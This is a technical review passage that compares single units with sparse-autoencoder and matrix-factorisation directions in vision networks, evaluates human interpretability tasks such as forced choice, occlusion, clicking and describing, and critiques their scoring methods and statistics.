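*Dictionary methods* try to find the combinations. They describe the activations of a layer as a sum of *directions*, each of which is a fixed pattern of activity across the units. In a sparse autoencoder, one part of the program computes how strongly each direction is present, and another adds the directions back together to reconstruct the original activations. If x is the list of activations and dᵢ is a direction with strength fᵢ, then

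x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ,

where b is a constant and most of the strengths are zero. Training adjusts the directions to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Colin and colleagues used autoencoders with 7,680 directions for most of their models, ten times the number of units in the layer, and allowed only 38 to be active for any one patch of a picture. Because so few may be active at once, each direction has to capture a pattern that recurs, and researchers hope that it will be a single recognisable one.

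Researchers can then treat a direction like a unit, ranking photographs by its strength and showing people both ends of the list. But unlike a network's units, the directions depend on how the autoencoder learned them. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each of their six models from a different random starting point, only 50 to 84 per cent of the original directions had a counterpart in the second. Their test was lenient, counting two directions as counterparts if the angle between them was less than 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). The reconstructions also accounted for only 71 to 90 per cent of the variance in the activations.

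These problems don't necessarily distort comparisons between models. On a task in which people point to where a feature appears, restricting the analysis to directions with a counterpart changed each model's score by at most about 3 points. But a score for a single direction is harder to use in later work if rerunning the training might not produce that direction again.

### Units against dictionary directions

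*Local vs distributed representations* used a simpler dictionary method, *non-negative matrix factorisation*, to compare units with directions in the forced-choice task. If each row of a table A holds the activations for one input, the method looks for two smaller tables U and V, with no negative entries, whose product UV is as close as possible to A. The rows of V are the directions, and U contains their strengths for each input. Because no entry is negative, the directions can't cancel one another out.

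For each unit, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most and split the layer's activations on them into ten directions. They chose the direction that was most often the strongest, ranked the photographs by it, and built trials from the ranking. A random direction might have captured only noise, and choosing the direction that mattered most to the model's predictions would have favoured the dictionary, since nobody had selected the units that way.

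The table gives the results from the revised version. Each person judged either units or directions. Experiments II and III included the control for what the pictures show.

| Experiment | Network | Single units | Dictionary directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% | 4.7 points |
| II | ResNet-50 | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% | 8.9 points |
| III | VGG16 | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% | 4.4 points |

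People did significantly better with directions in all three experiments, but none of the differences reached the 10 points that the nine-model study treated as practically relevant.

The researchers also checked that the directions affect the network's output. They set each direction or unit to zero and measured how much the output for the predicted label fell. The drop did not differ significantly between directions and units in ResNet-50, and it was slightly larger for directions in VGG16.

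One could object that the comparison favours directions. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the dictionary may separate them, and the experiment then tests only the more common pattern. People will find a set of cats easier to recognise than a mixture, but recognising the cats doesn't explain the unit's response to cars. To account for everything the unit does, researchers would have to test several directions, some of which might be much harder to interpret. The revised paper lists as a related limitation that the study didn't apply the dictionary method to a layer's activations as a whole.

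Directions may also score higher because their photographs look more alike. The top photographs for a unit all have a high activation of that unit in common. The top photographs for a direction tend to share a pattern of activation across many units, so they are probably similar in more respects. People could then match a query to them more easily by overall appearance, even without an idea of what the direction represents. The automated score would show how much of the gap a program can reproduce from visual similarity alone.

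Other studies support the general finding with different methods. Klindt and colleagues used their similarity-based score to search convolutional networks for directions and found some that were more interpretable than single units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for the principal components of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. A layer can't have more of them than it has units, so their advantage can't come from separating more features than there are units. This suggests that some features are merely distributed, like the stripes and dots in the two-unit layer.

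*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used a small automated evaluation to rate the images generated for 100 randomly chosen neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features. The neurons had a success rate of only 28 per cent, and the paper uses the comparison to justify studying the features instead. No people took part, so the evaluation can't show that people would have had the same difficulty.

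The case against single units is weaker in language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that certain neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. This result is about how few components are needed to trace a computation, and components that are useful for tracing can still be hard for people to recognise. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a dictionary is always better.

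### Does the kind of unit change which layer or model comes out ahead?

With dictionary directions, scores rose with depth in both networks (r = 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16). With single units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. *Local vs distributed representations* concludes that directions help more in deeper layers. This is plausible, since deeper layers have more complex features and a network may have more of them to fit in, but a significant correlation doesn't necessarily differ from a non-significant one. If the correlations are treated as independent, with just under 80 units per network, those for directions and single units differ by about 1.7 standard errors in ResNet-50 and less than 1 in VGG16.

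The comparison between the two networks is more convincing. ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored about the same with single units, but ResNet-50 was 3.6 points ahead with directions. The published p-value of .016 for this lead corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .03. How much each network gained from switching from units to directions is more informative. ResNet-50 gained 8.9 points and VGG16 gained 4.4, and the 4.5-point difference is nearly three standard errors, judging by the published margins. These margins may leave out some of the variation between units, in which case the evidence is somewhat weaker.

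The proposed explanation is that ResNet-50 spreads its features over more units, so testing single units would put it at a greater disadvantage than VGG16. The researchers measured this spread with an index that is 1 for a direction consisting of a single unit and 0 for one spread evenly over all units. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. The revised paper interprets the lower value as a sign of more superposition, but under the definitions in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, it shows only that the features are more distributed. The 2026 abstract by Colin and colleagues is more cautious and calls the representations "potentially more superposed".

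Two networks are too few to confirm this explanation, but they do show the problem with ranking models by their units. A model could score low in the nine-model study because people find its features hard to recognise, or because its features are recognisable but don't correspond to single units.

### A score belongs to a unit and an explanation

The choice of reference images can also change the ranking. Robust ResNet-50 did not stand out among the nine models when participants saw natural exemplars, but with synthetic images it scored significantly higher than every other model tested with them except GoogLeNet. Its training may have made its units easier to illustrate by optimisation without making photographs more informative about them.

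The same is true of single units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared each unit's score with photographs to its score with synthetic images and found a clear correlation in some models but not in others. Part of the mismatch must be noise. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2024 that noise limits even a perfect predictor to a correlation of 0.82 with the human scores. If both sets of human scores are this noisy, the highest correlation to expect between them is about 0.82², or 0.67. A moderate correlation may therefore reflect a fairly strong relationship, but noise alone can't easily explain why some models show almost no correlation.

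According to the 2024 paper, its automated score is not a general property of a unit because it depends on the explanation method. The paper suggests combining scores from several methods to get a more general one. Researchers would then have to decide how to combine them. An average would give a middling score to a unit that photographs explain perfectly but synthetic images don't explain at all, even though people could understand the unit from the photographs alone. Taking the best score would instead measure whether any available method can show people what the unit responds to.

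## Which other tasks have been proposed, and what do they measure?

Several later tasks are meant to remove the shortcuts people can use when the two query photographs are different. In one, people see the same photograph twice with different parts hidden. In others, instead of choosing, they point to a feature in a new photograph, describe it in words, or predict how strongly it responds.

### The same photograph with different parts hidden

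In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the forced choice but made both query images from one photograph that strongly activates the unit. They covered part of the photograph with a plain square whose sides were 40 per cent as long as the photograph's. They searched all possible positions for the square, then used the one that gave the lowest activation for one query and the one that gave the highest for the other. Participants saw nine maximally activating reference images and chose the query they thought activated the unit more strongly.

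The instructions use a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water. The reference images contain bird-like shapes, and the square hides the bird in one query and the dog in the other. Someone who recognises the bird shapes will choose the picture in which the bird is still visible. The researchers regard this as a test of causal understanding, since people who know what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict how hiding part of the picture affects its activation.

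The main experiment used 18 of the Inception V1 units from the first study. Five groups of 50 crowd workers answered 18 main trials each, without feedback. One group saw no references. The other four saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Scores rose only from 60 per cent without references to between 66 and 68 per cent with them. People did no better with the blurred photographs than with the other references, even though the blurring showed them which part mattered.

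The researchers also calculated how well someone could do by ignoring the unit and following a simple rule. One rule is to choose the query whose square covers the more uniform area, such as a patch of sky. Another is to choose the one that leaves more of the main object visible, as judged by three of the researchers. Each rule gives the right answer in about 63 per cent of trials, within five percentage points of the best group's accuracy.

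The rule about the main object may be right more than 63 per cent of the time. That figure is an average over the three judges, and when the researchers combined the judgements by majority vote, the rule reached 70 ± 2%, more than any group of crowd workers. In 58 of the 180 trials the judges could not settle on a main object, so the calculation used a random choice, which is right half the time. The rule must therefore have been right in about 80 per cent of the other 122 trials ((0.70 × 180 − 29) / 122 ≈ 0.80). This task stops people from matching whole scenes, but they can still do well by keeping the main object visible.

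Participants may have done something similar. Among the simple rules, their choices agreed most with those of a program that predicts where people look in a picture and keeps that part visible. But the agreement was modest, and no comparison exceeded 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The fixed size of the square also limits the task, as the researchers acknowledge. If a unit responds to eyes, the square may hide a whole face, and a participant who thinks the unit responds to faces will get the same score as one who has the right idea. If a unit responds to fur and the animal fills the picture, no single square removes all the fur, so the two queries may activate the unit almost equally. Scores tended to be higher when the activations differed more. People may therefore score low on a unit they understand because its feature is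 spread across the image.

### The same task with units that stand for classes

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) adapted the task to evaluate MACO, their method for generating feature visualizations. Older methods often produce noisy images for newer networks. MACO treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). It fixes the magnitudes at their average in natural photographs and optimizes only the phases, which keeps fine-grained noise from dominating the image. An optional mask fades out the areas that mattered least during the optimization.

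The units came from the output layers of VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and each stood for one of 19 classes, such as peacock, broccoli or computer mouse. Participants saw MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, images made with the older method of Olah and colleagues, or no references. Each participant completed 57 trials, one for each combination of class and network.

In a pilot with 42 people, even participants without references were right in 83 per cent of trials. The square that left the activation highest often fell on the background, so people could follow the main-object rule and choose the picture in which the object was visible. This rule works especially well for output units because the class they represent is usually the subject of the photograph. For the main experiment, Fel and colleagues moved the high-activation square onto another object in the photograph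 or a different part of the same object.

They analysed the answers of 174 people and reported the results as differences in log-odds, where a proportion correct of p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)). Compared with having no references, MACO raised the log-odds by 0.69 with the mask and 0.92 without it. The published differences imply that the older method raised them by 0.26, which was not significant. If people scored 60 per cent without references, they would score about 66 per cent with the older method, 75 per cent with MACO and the mask, and 79 per cent with MACO and no mask.

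Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand what causes a unit's activation. The experiment shows that people can recognise more in MACO images. But a participant who sees a peacock in the reference images only has to find the peacock in the photograph, and units in the middle of a network often respond to things that have no name. The experiment also had no group that saw photographs as references, so it can't show whether MACO is better than natural exemplars, which had worked better than the older method in the original task.

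### Pointing to a feature in a new photograph

Colin and colleagues removed the second query in 2026, after their control experiment showed that people can succeed by elimination. They used two new tasks to compare six vision transformers, testing sparse autoencoder features instead of single units. In both tasks, participants see a MACO image of the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap for each photograph that marks where the feature responds. Neither task includes minimally activating images.

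In the clicking task, participants see a new photograph and click where they expect the feature to appear. In the describing task, they write a short description of the feature. The instructions warn them that the feature may not be about the main object in the picture.

To test comparable features in every model, the researchers picked 559 ImageNet photographs, each from a different broad category. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction. This gave 1,677 clicking trials per model, but some features came up repeatedly, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. For the describing task, they chose about 300 features per model, spread evenly from low to high clicking scores. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

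ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs, which is called supervised training. The other four are *foundation models*, large models that researchers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures paired with text. The table gives median scores. The second column of clicking scores comes from a check that uses a different kind of heatmap.

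| Model | Training | Clicking | Clicking, other heatmap | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | supervised | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
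| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than ViT-B, a supervised model of the same size. ViT-B has a clicking score of 86, while the foundation models score between 71 and 79.7. But ViT-S, the smaller supervised model, scores less than one point higher than CLIP and DINOv3. The clicking evidence that supervised training makes models more interpretable therefore comes mostly from one network, ViT-B.

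Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, report a result in the same direction using only the clicking task. This adds little independent support, since the work comes from the same group and uses the same method.

### How a click becomes a score

A heatmap gives every pixel of the new photograph a value. Let p be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the one at the clicked spot, so that p = 0.9 means the click landed at the 90th percentile. Let m be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

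s = 0.5 − 0.5 · (m − p) / m, if p is below m, and

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise.

The coldest pixel scores about 0, a pixel at the mean scores 0.5, and the hottest scores 1. If the mean is at the 70th percentile, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.83, and a click at the 35th scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.25. The table above shows the clicking scores multiplied by 100.

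Colin and colleagues say this formula fixes chance at 0.5 for every feature and model, which makes the scores comparable. We can check this claim by calculating the average score of someone who clicks at random. The calculation below is not in the paper.

A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, if we ignore pixels with identical values. With probability m it lands below the mean, where scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. With probability 1 − m it lands above the mean, where scores average 0.75. The expected score is therefore

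0.25m + 0.75(1 − m) = 0.75 − 0.5m.

This equals 0.5 only if m = 0.5, so the chance score isn't fixed. Because the score depends on percentiles, random clicks can average a score other than 0.5, even though the heat they find averages to the mean and the formula gives 0.5 to a pixel with the mean heat.

The value of m depends on the shape of the heatmap. A focal feature, which responds in one small area, has a few very hot pixels that pull the mean above the values of most other pixels, so m is high. For a diffuse feature, m may be near 0.5, or lower if the heatmap is warm almost everywhere with a few cold areas.

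| Percentile of the mean | Typical heatmap | Expected score of a random click | Score of a click at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40th | warm almost everywhere | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 50th | evenly balanced | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 70th | one fairly large hot area | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 90th | one small hot spot | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The formula therefore puts focal features at a disadvantage. Random clicks score lower on them, as do clicks at any given percentile below the very top. If a focal feature and a less focal one both score 0.8, people beat random clicking by more on the focal one.

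The scoring bias matters for one of the study's main findings, that models with more focal features had higher clicking scores (ρ = 0.91, p = .011). The bias works against this correlation, so correcting the scores would probably strengthen it. The correction could still change the order of models with similar scores, such as ViT-S, CLIP and DINOv3, if their heatmaps differ in shape.

The percentile p is itself a simple measure with a fixed chance level, since random clicks average 0.5 on any heatmap. Colin and colleagues rejected it because heatmaps differ so much in shape. Their objection is reasonable. If a feature responds almost equally across half the picture, a click anywhere in that half is a good answer, but p ranges from 0.5 to 1 there. One could instead keep their formula and measure how far each score lies above the chance level, 0.75 − 0.5m.

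Someone who doesn't understand a feature is also unlikely to click at random. They would probably click on the main object, as the 83 per cent in the MACO pilot suggests. This strategy may also score well in the clicking task, because the researchers chose features that matter for predicting a photograph's label. Supervised models learn to predict labels, so their features might lie on the labelled object more often than those of other models. ViT-B could then score higher even if people understood its features no better. Colin and colleagues report no condition in which people click without seeing the explanation, and adding one would be the best way to test this.

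### Does the choice of heatmap matter?

The clicking task also needs a method for deciding where a feature responds. Colin and colleagues used RISE, which hides random parts of a photograph many times and records how the activation changes. Participants saw RISE heatmaps next to the nine photographs, and the researchers scored their clicks against a RISE heatmap of the new photograph. Participants might therefore score better by learning what RISE heatmaps tend to look like, as well as by understanding the feature.

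As a check, Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC. Every model's score fell, by 6 to 14 points. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.714 (p = .111). They say the broad order of the models stayed the same, which is true at the extremes, where ViT-B remained first and DINOv2 and SigLIP remained in the last two places.

The difference between supervised and foundation models was less consistent across the two methods. ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The HSIC and RISE heatmaps mostly match on the hottest part of a picture, since the peak of an HSIC heatmap typically scores between 0.89 and 0.95 on the RISE heatmap. They may differ more elsewhere, where many of the less accurate clicks land.

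### Judging a description

The describing task doesn't require a location, but it does require a way to judge whether a description is good. Colin and colleagues used CLIP, which measures how well a text fits a picture. They cut a small square around the hottest point in each of the nine photographs and averaged the similarity between the squares and the description. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with pictures of other features averaged 0.19. They measured agreement between descriptions with a program that compares the meaning of sentences.

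Cutting out squares helps reward precise answers. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" fit the full photographs equally well (0.31 each), but the longer description fits the squares better (0.29 against 0.26).

A vague or mistaken description can still score well. If a feature responds to scales and all nine squares show parts of fish, "fish" will fit them, and people may also agree on it. The task requires people to put an idea into words to earn points, but they can still mistake the subject of the photographs for the feature.

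CLIP, the original judge, was also one of the six models tested, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other judges. The two supervised models came first and second with all seven judges, and SigLIP came last every time, even when it was the judge. This ranking was much more consistent than the clicking result. The scores of individual descriptions varied more. CLIP's scores correlated with the other judges' at about 0.70 to 0.91 according to the appendix, though the main text gives a slightly higher range.

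Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an outside judge has biases, and argue that using the same judge for every model keeps them constant. But a judge trained on captions may be biased towards descriptions of things with common names, and a model trained on labels may have more features that fit such names. Using the same judge would then give label-trained models an advantage. Switching to another judge trained on captions wouldn't reveal this bias, but asking people to predict a feature's activation on new pictures from its description could.

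The two tasks ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.84 between clicking scores and the fit of descriptions. The researchers take this as a sign that the tasks measure a stable property of the models. However, participants in both tasks saw the same kinds of explanation. If MACO or RISE works less well for DINOv2, for example, that model would score lower on both tasks.

These correlations are all based on six models, five of them about the same size. The study found no significant relationship between interpretability and performance on other tasks, and concluded that the two are largely independent. The correlation between clicking results and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48. With six models, the approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with either a strong trade-off or none.

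### Predicting activations across a picture

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) tests more of a feature's activation range. People described a sparse autoencoder feature, then predicted its activation on patches of new images, on a scale from 0 to 2. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Answers unrelated to the feature should score about 0 on average, whatever the shape of the feature's response.

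The study had only 16 participants and two features, which most people recognised as branches and water. Average scores were 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, but they varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.31. Participants found predicting harder than describing, so people who can name a feature correctly may still be unsure how strongly it will respond in a particular place.

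A correlation can't be calculated when a feature is inactive throughout an image, which was true of six of the 20 test images. Chiaburu and colleagues analysed these separately, and 7 of the 16 people recognised that the feature was absent in all or nearly all of them. Those people had also written more detailed descriptions. This is a small result, but the clicking task doesn't measure whether people can tell when a feature is absent.

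The study takes the real activations from the autoencoder, so it needs no heatmap method. But vision transformers pass information between patches, so a feature may be active at one patch because of something in another. A person who correctly identifies the cause could then lose points for marking the patch that contains it instead of the patch where the feature is active.

### What the forced choice still does better

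In the original forced-choice task, the network's own activations determine the correct answer, so researchers don't have to choose a heatmap method or rely on another model to evaluate a sentence. Guessing gives the right answer half the time for every unit, however its response is distributed across the picture. The version with hidden patches has both advantages, but people who ignore the unit can beat chance by following the main object.

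The forced choice can also test features that have no location. A unit might respond to dim lighting or to a texture that covers the whole picture. People could learn to recognise such a feature from photographs, but asking them to click on it would make little sense. Participants in a forced choice also don't have to put what they see into words, whereas Colin and colleagues recruited only native English speakers.

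The forced choice also has the advantage of including a photograph that activates the unit very weakly. A participant who thinks that a unit responds to all birds, when it responds only to owls, may choose the wrong photograph if the weakly activating one shows a sparrow. In the clicking task, the same person would click on the owl and get a high score. The forced choice tests for this mistake only when such a pair happens to come up, but researchers could choose the pairs deliberately.

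Researchers could use the hidden patch to link the clicking task more directly to the activations. They could cover the spot where a participant clicked, run the photograph through the network again, and compare the fall in activation with the largest fall that a patch of that size can cause. The result would still depend on the size of the patch, but it would show whether the participant had found something that the feature responds to. Researchers who had kept the positions of the clicks would need no new participants.
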